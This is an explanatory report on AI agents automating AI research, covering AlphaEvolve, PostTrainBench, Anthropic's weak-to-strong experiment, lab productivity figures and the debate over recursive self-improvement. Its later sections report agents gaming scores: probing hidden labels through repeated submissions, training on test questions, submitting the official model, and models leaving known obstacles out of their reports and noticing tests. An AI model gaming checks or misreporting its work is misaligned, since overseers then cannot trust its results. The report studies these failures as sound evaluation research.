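| AlphaChip | The netlist and the scoring formula | Estimated wire length, congestion and density | One layout, without detailed wiring |

A score that takes little compute makes a wide search possible, but it can reward things that don't matter in real use. Chen and colleagues wanted an optimiser for training runs more than 10,000 times larger than their search tasks. In about half of 50 searches, the programs soon began to improve on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones. The researchers therefore retested promising programs on tasks ten times and then a hundred times as large, dropping those that fell behind AdamW. Primer's search similarly favoured a very wide fully connected part, which helped greatly in models with 35 million weights but much less in larger ones.

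Even a large model's loss can be a poor guide to its performance on practical tasks. Zhao and colleagues found two changes that kept the loss within 2% to 3% of the baseline but lowered scores on such tasks by 6 to 16 points. A search based only on loss could easily accept such a change. Estimated wire length has the same weakness in chip layout, because the speed and power use of the finished chip are what count.

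People therefore still had to choose the score, check the winners under realistic conditions and remove useless parts. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* describes a similar division of labour in the first commercial chip-design tools based on machine learning. Engineers set a design's function and goals, and the tools then looked for better ways to implement it.

Generating candidates by random changes was also wasteful. About nine in ten programs in the search that produced Lion duplicated an earlier program's calculation, although the software could recognise the duplicates without running them. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve later still scored candidates automatically but had language models propose the changes.

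## Language-model agents that write machine-learning code, 2023 to 2026

A language model trained on large amounts of code can read a program and propose an edit that a programmer might make, whereas the search that produced Lion altered programs at random. The edit can use any part of the programming language, so researchers no longer have to list the permitted parts of the language in advance. They still decide which parts of the program may change and how to score the result.

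Google DeepMind first described such a system, FunSearch, in 2023. FunSearch prompted a language model with some of the better programs found so far, ran the new program the model wrote, and kept it if it scored well. It found both ways to construct new mathematical objects and rules for making decisions before all the data are known. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, appeared in May 2025. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems.

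| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it edits | One function, up to 10–20 lines of Python | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Scoring a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one CPU | Can take hours on many chips |
| Proposals needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small ones, with no benefit from larger ones | Better results with stronger ones |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Also test results, instructions and background |

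A system that needs fewer proposals can test each one for longer. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate. At that rate, testing a thousand candidates takes 100,000 hours, and testing a million would take 100 million.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

The user supplies a working but possibly crude program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a program that trains an image classifier.

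| Step | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Program database | AlphaEvolve picks a program to improve and others as inspiration | The current program has an accuracy of 86.2%, an earlier one 79.6% |
| Prompt | AlphaEvolve combines the programs, their scores and instructions | The prompt asks for a new idea based on expert knowledge |
| Proposed edit | A Gemini model writes replacements for certain lines | Six blocks of layers instead of three, and AdamW instead of Adam |
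| Evaluation | The scoring function runs the new program | It trains the new network and measures its accuracy |
| Selection | The program and its scores enter the database | A good score makes the program a likely starting point for later edits |

Google's 2017 controller could have proposed the extra layers but not the new optimiser. The language model's weights do not change during the search. If it makes a bad proposal, the program crashes or scores badly, and the search continues.

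AlphaEvolve used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for most proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional, higher-quality ones. To save computing time, it can test each new program on easy cases first and continue only if the results are promising.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to preserve variety among the programs AlphaEvolve keeps, since if it kept only the best one, all later proposals would be variations on it. One is to develop several separate populations of programs side by side. The other is to keep the best programs of different kinds, such as short ones and long ones.

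### Results at Google

One of AlphaEvolve's programs helps decide which machine in Google's data centres runs which job. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, and matching jobs to machines better puts that capacity to use. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the program had been in use for over a year and recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. The program is readable code, so engineers can check and debug it.

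AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini by 23%, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%, according to Google Cloud. The gap between the two figures follows from how little of the training time this kernel takes up. If a kernel takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

share of total time saved = f × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the bracket is 0.187. A 1% saving requires f to be 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. The other 94.7% of the training time stays the same, however fast the kernel gets.

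| Speed of the kernel | Total training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times as fast | 1.0% |
| 2 times as fast | 2.7% |
| 10 times as fast | 4.8% |
| Infinitely fast | 5.3% |

This was presumably only one of several kernels that multiply matrices, and chips also spend time moving data. A 1% saving is still useful because it shortens a 100-day training run by a day. But the compute used to train leading models grows by 1% in less than three days at the pace seen between 2010 and 2024.

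In the third result, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a TPU arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. Novikov and colleagues call this a functionally equivalent simplification, meaning that the circuit gives the same results with fewer parts. According to VentureBeat, TPU designers checked that the circuit was still correct before Google added the change to a forthcoming chip. Jeff Dean later described the design as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon.

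Google now uses AlphaEvolve regularly in designing TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that in two days the system found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. These are the companies' own figures, and they do not show how often the method failed.

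Search time also leaves out the work of setting up the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions.

### Successors that write kernels

Other groups soon built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Several systems from 2026 write GPU kernels, since a computer can easily check a kernel's output and measure its speed.

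The agent in *CAKE* (2026) wrote a kernel for a new kind of attention without seeing the official kernel's code. On Nvidia's B200, its kernel ran about twice as fast as the official one on average across six input sizes. The system in *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) started from an expert-written kernel for k-means, a method for sorting data into groups, and made it 1.71 times as fast on the default task, but no faster where memory speed was the limit. In another test, on a kernel for language-model inference, two attempts reached 72% and 69% of the speed of the version already in production.

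A kernel's speed depends heavily on the sizes of the matrices it multiplies. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) warns that speed-ups measured on a few sizes shrink in real use, so a search for faster kernels needs a score that covers the sizes used in practice.

### Agents that train other models

An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could carry out post-training, the stage that turns a model trained only to predict text into a useful assistant. For each task, the agent received a base model, one test to prepare it for, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, but no training data or starter code. There were 28 tasks, which paired each of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion weights) with each of seven tests.

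In one test run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a base model to write short programs. It found a public dataset, removed examples that resembled the test, and started training on the remaining 203,178. Training timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. The model would not load until the agent found and downloaded a missing file. It then used the remaining time for a larger training run. The model's accuracy rose from 0% to 37.3%, and using Claude cost $4.62.

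The average scores below give more weight to tests on which official post-training brings smaller gains. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and TrainExplorer come from *TrainExplorer* (November 2026).

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% |
| Base models with examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 23.2% |
| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| Trained by TrainExplorer, using the language model GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
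| Official post-trained versions | 51.1% |

The first gains are the easiest because base models often give correct answers in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt raise their score to 18.1% without any training. Scores well above that are more impressive, and they rose quickly during 2026.

Agents sometimes beat the developer's own version of a model on a single test. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version scored 67%. But the agent trained the model only for this test, while Google's version also has to hold conversations, write and do mathematics.

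The agents rarely changed their approach. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and spent most of their effort adjusting the data and settings. TrainExplorer, designed to counter this, plans with a library of over 300 research papers and changes one component at a time to isolate the effect of each change. It switched strategy in 37.5% of cases and scored 39.0%, compared with 9.5% and 31.7% for Claude Code, a more general agent program using the same language model.

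### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving agents an open research problem with an automatic score. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

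score = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and training on correct labels would give 80%, a strong model that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents shared their findings and code, worked for 800 hours in total, and cost about $18,000. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could test many ideas.

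The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit answers to the test server as often as they liked. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another worked on mathematics and not on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods in Anthropic's production training with Claude Sonnet 4, it gained 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They suspected that they had not drawn enough information out of the model, so this one attempt does not rule out the method working at scale.

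When the nine agents chose their own approaches, they soon concentrated on a few. They made faster progress and reached a higher score when each started with a different research direction. They did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because it kept them from running a small test before a full experiment. Both TrainExplorer's library and the assigned directions gave the agents a variety of ideas that they had not produced on their own.

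### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint from November 2026, a model with 27 billion weights examined its wrong answers and wrote code that directly changed some of its weights, without gradients or further training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article produced by an automated newsroom, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five in the eight sessions that produced this edit. The other two submitted edits gained 4.0 and 0.5 points. Every session began with the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or damaged themselves. The evidence covers only mathematics problems and one family of models, and The Rio Times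 found no independent replication.

### Raising the score without doing the task

Anthropic's agents also found ways to score well without solving the weak-to-strong problem. The test server returned only a score, but an agent could find a correct label by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed and comparing the scores. In the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they needed no labels from the weak model. Running the programs would be sensible in practice, but it does not help explain how a strong model can learn from a weak one.

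Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers therefore recommend testing every method on entirely new datasets.

PostTrainBench prohibited agents from training on the test questions or submitting a different model. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check for violations, and it flagged 23 cases of forbidden training data in one group of agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times in its training data. Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from a test and renamed the functions. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official post-trained model and disclosed this in a code comment.

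Some violations do not look deliberate. One agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early on that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models, but about four and a half hours later it did so. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could still use.

Runs with detected violations received the base model's score, so they did not inflate the published averages. But the checker can miss violations or report false ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average and the most reported violations, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding loopholes, but their results support this only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest average and no reported violations.

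### Agents that write whole papers

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents the AI Scientist, a system that proposes a research idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data and writes the paper. According to Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the system, its first version started from a code template written by people. A later version worked without templates.

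The developers submitted three papers written by the system to blind review at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One, which reported that a technique had failed to improve how neural networks learn, scored above the acceptance threshold. The developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. None of the three met the standard of the main conference.

Passing peer review once is limited evidence. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite this experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and use a different test. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked researchers who had worked on the original papers to review the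 results. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the tabular data given to a model no longer resemble its earlier data.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and access to GPUs. It did all the engineering, including searching the literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing its computing environment. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected it to get stuck on technical errors. The reviewers found its first ideas reasonable and much like their own early ones, and they found a few minor findings interesting.

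They still clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the first results were poor. In the personality project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. Both agents spent less than half of their language-model budget.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. Another copy of the model reviewed their drafts over 15 rounds and never recommended acceptance. Its reviews contained many of the objections that the human reviewers later raised, mixed with minor ones. The agents responded by qualifying their claims instead of designing a better study. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to misrepresent data or results. The agents gave up attractive claims when the experiments did not support them.

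The test covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and they might have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, so Claude and its software were not the only cause. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

AlphaEvolve and Anthropic's agents succeeded because they worked on problems with a quick automatic score, which these failed attempts lacked. Such a score lets an agent try hundreds or thousands of ideas and discard most of them, so it doesn't need good judgement about any single one. With an open question, the agent has to decide what would count as an answer and whether a failed experiment means that the idea is wrong or that the test was too weak, and it may learn only at the end that it chose badly.

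A reliable AI reviewer could provide the missing score, and agents could then learn from it by trial and error. The reviewer in this experiment correctly rejected both papers, but this does not show that it can recognise good research. Kirgis and colleagues also do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies involves open questions rather than improving a measurable score.

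## How much AI research AI does inside the laboratories

Outsiders see little of the research inside leading AI companies. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published figures on how they use AI in their own development. The figures cover the amount of code AI wrote, the hours agents ran or the tasks agents finished, but none directly measures how fast research advances.

### Who writes the code

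In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. At Google, AI generated about 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with engineers reviewing the results, as Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* (2026).

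Measuring AI's contribution by its share of code gives a long routine file more weight than the one line that makes a training run work. That share also rises when people ask AI for code that nobody would otherwise have written. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Incentives can also raise such figures. Jacobs writes that Google has in some cases included the use of AI tools in performance reviews.

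In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's overall research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the figure depends on which work they classified as led by Claude. The share of work Claude led may also differ from its share of the resulting progress.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal, as in a test that Anthropic repeats for every new model. Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without changing what the program does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

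To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic selected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the test shows that the models are improving but not that they choose better than researchers.

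### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide what to work on and which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced.

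By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday the staff worked. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. But an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, since an agent may spend it on an approach that fails, and several agents may repeat the same work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time yields 3.1 times the research. Researchers ran more experiments than ever before, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025.

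In October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day. This is not directly comparable with the 3.1, because calendar days include weekends. With a five-day working week, it would be about eight agent-workdays per human workday.

Success rates are more informative. In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported how often agents completed tasks on their own.

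| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and to estimate how long they would have taken a person, leaving out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours of human work in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention.

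The results vary widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the November report.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
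| Writing code for inference systems | 25% |

These differences make the trend harder to interpret. If researchers gave agents ten monitoring tasks and ten inference-code tasks, the average success rate would be 52%. With fifteen monitoring tasks and five inference-code tasks, it would be 65.5%, even though the agents were no better at either. OpenAI warns that part of the reported gain may come from such changes in what researchers delegate. These changes can also lower the success rate, because people tend to give a better agent harder work.

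A single impressive case can also be misleading. In July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, after a brief prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol found the training configuration, selected the GPUs and ran the post-training script. This saves an engineer's time, but it is closer to launching a training run than to inventing a new training method.

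OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. Pretraining researchers credited people with all of the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

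### Amdahl's law

AlphaEvolve's faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, and the same arithmetic applies to research. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers devised for programs that run partly in parallel, gives the effect on a whole job:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI speeds up 80 hours of the work tenfold. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast.

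| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20.0 |

Anthropic's figure of 80% for merged code is not an estimate of p, because a researcher's job also includes choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and working out what the results mean. If writing code had taken 30% of a researcher's time, making it ten times faster would speed up the whole job by a factor of only 1.4. In the 100-hour example, the work that AI cannot speed up grows from 20% of the total time to 71%. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and says that computing power may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Anthropic expects problems with human review if engineers cannot read code as fast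 as Claude writes it.

The law assumes people keep doing the same work in the same order, which is not quite true in a laboratory. A researcher can plan the next experiment while four agents work on the current one. People also take on projects they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated they would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of labour, because it is unlikely to have assigned anyone to the job for that long.

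### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI treats the ability to speed up AI development as a possible danger, as it does biological, chemical and cybersecurity abilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open unprecedented ones. A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024.

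OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated in July that none of the three models in that family reached High for self-improvement. In November the company concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra reached High but the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the five tests it used.

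| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a kernel for an OpenAI chip that gives the same output as a reference kernel but runs faster |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model on one task with limited time and computing power |
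| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a machine-learning competition and predict new examples |

The first two tests belong to an initial stage and the other three to a secondary stage. Mowshowitz calls the improvement on NanoGPT "a huge jump". He doubts that the five tests give a full picture but thinks they are good enough when combined with experience using the model inside the company.

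In all five tests, the model gets a fully defined problem with a checkable answer. The agents of 2025 and 2026 did best on problems of this kind. Such problems suit the High threshold, because an engineer usually works on problems that someone else has chosen. The tests provide little evidence on whether the model could run a research programme.

OpenAI's November survey matches the wording of the threshold more closely. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. The researchers work for the company that makes the model, and the survey recorded their preferences rather than measuring gains. But a result this lopsided would be surprising if the model were much less useful than such an engineer.

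The same system card gives reasons to check the model's work. According to findings Mowshowitz quotes from it, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing when it was being tested. OpenAI describes the danger that a model alters an experiment's results or misleads researchers about the experiment. The error could then affect the training and safety measures of later models.

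### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimates a task's difficulty from how long human experts need for it, and measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original measure combined three collections of tasks, because no single collection was both easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and some of the longest take eight hours or more.

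It then fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model itself works, and a model with a one-hour horizon still fails at many shorter tasks.

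Anthropic gives horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. It puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, compared with seven months in the earlier trend. (Those two Claude models alone would imply a little over three months.)

METR reported a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Mythos Preview and considers higher estimates unreliable with its current tasks. It needs enough tasks on both sides of the point where a model fails half the time, and few of its tasks are that long. Suppose an estimate of 16 hours rested on ten tasks and the model solved five. Solving one more would raise the success rate from 50% to 60% and, with β at 1, the horizon to 24 hours.

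In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus praised how METR constructed its tasks but objected to measuring their difficulty by how long humans take and to setting the threshold at a 50% success rate. One task, writing a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. It comes with a 3,000-word specification, which an employee given a vague request by a colleague would not have.

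In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the benchmark with the companies' internal data. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on real work only for tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend with a general index of AI capability gives task lengths 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts predict.

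Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the code, while someone who knows it well may work up to ten times faster. That still leaves a three- to fourfold difference, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. The gap also depends on the 80% criterion, since agents at OpenAI succeed at nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

Naam's comparison is good evidence that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can be trusted with two days of laboratory work. It is weaker evidence that the models are improving slowly. The benchmark's tasks are fixed, but researchers change what they delegate. If they give better agents harder work, the length of real tasks that agents complete successfully could stay the same even as the agents improve.

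### Has research become faster?

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. By October, users of the company's strongest internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

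METR had already found that people making such estimates can mistake a slowdown for a speed-up. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their code unusually well. A follow-up with newer tools pointed towards a speed-up, but METR did not trust the estimate of its size because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most.

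OpenAI instead asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, agents that make up for losing 40% of the team raise output per person by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, which is far below twelvefold. The choice was hypothetical, but it made people weigh the agents against something else they value.

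A whole company's pace of progress is harder to measure. In September Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. Its estimates of the speed-up then rose from 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

On 5 November METR published the first detailed outside examination, after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR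 estimated overall that progress for well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. This could fit even the twelvefold estimates, because by Amdahl's law, making 45% of the work 12 times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.7. METR nevertheless called the Slack polls very weak evidence, since people answered them with little effort.

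Most of the help came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, and it found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months. It had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in its conclusion about them.

Its estimate of the acceleration has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training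 compute does not settle this, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

Outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

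OpenAI's results suggest a much smaller change. On its internal version of the same index, the company's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. The two versions of the index may differ, and the earlier period already included some help from AI. But even though OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents elevenfold between May and October 2026, the company's index shows nothing close to the doubling that METR found at Anthropic.

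## Whether automated AI research would accelerate itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, the pace could stay at its new level. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that it would keep rising. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

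This argument leads only to one better machine, and an explosion requires two further premises. The first is that the process can repeat, because each new machine is also better at designing machines. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds this premise implicit in Good's text. The second is that the steps do not become too small or too slow. If every step were half as large as the one before, progress would never stop, but the total would never exceed twice the first step. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute Good's "unquestionably" on these grounds. Even if AI did all the research, progress could slow down because the remaining improvements are harder to find or because something other than research labour runs short.

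### A faster pace and a rising pace

People disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists behind that study, compare the definitions in a note for METR. Some use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for AI development without human help. It has already begun in the broadest sense, since AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1%, but not in the strictest.

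Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In a one-off speed-up, if software efficiency doubles once a year and AI tools permanently triple that pace, efficiency doubles three times a year from then on. In a self-sustaining acceleration, each doubling takes less time than the last, perhaps twelve months, then ten, then eight.

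A one-off speed-up can still have enormous effects. Over ten years, software that would have become about a thousand times as efficient at the old pace would become about a billion times as efficient at triple the pace. Several one-off gains in a row also look like a sustained acceleration while they last, so the gains at Anthropic are not yet enough to tell which is happening.

### The growth model

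Most analyses start from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

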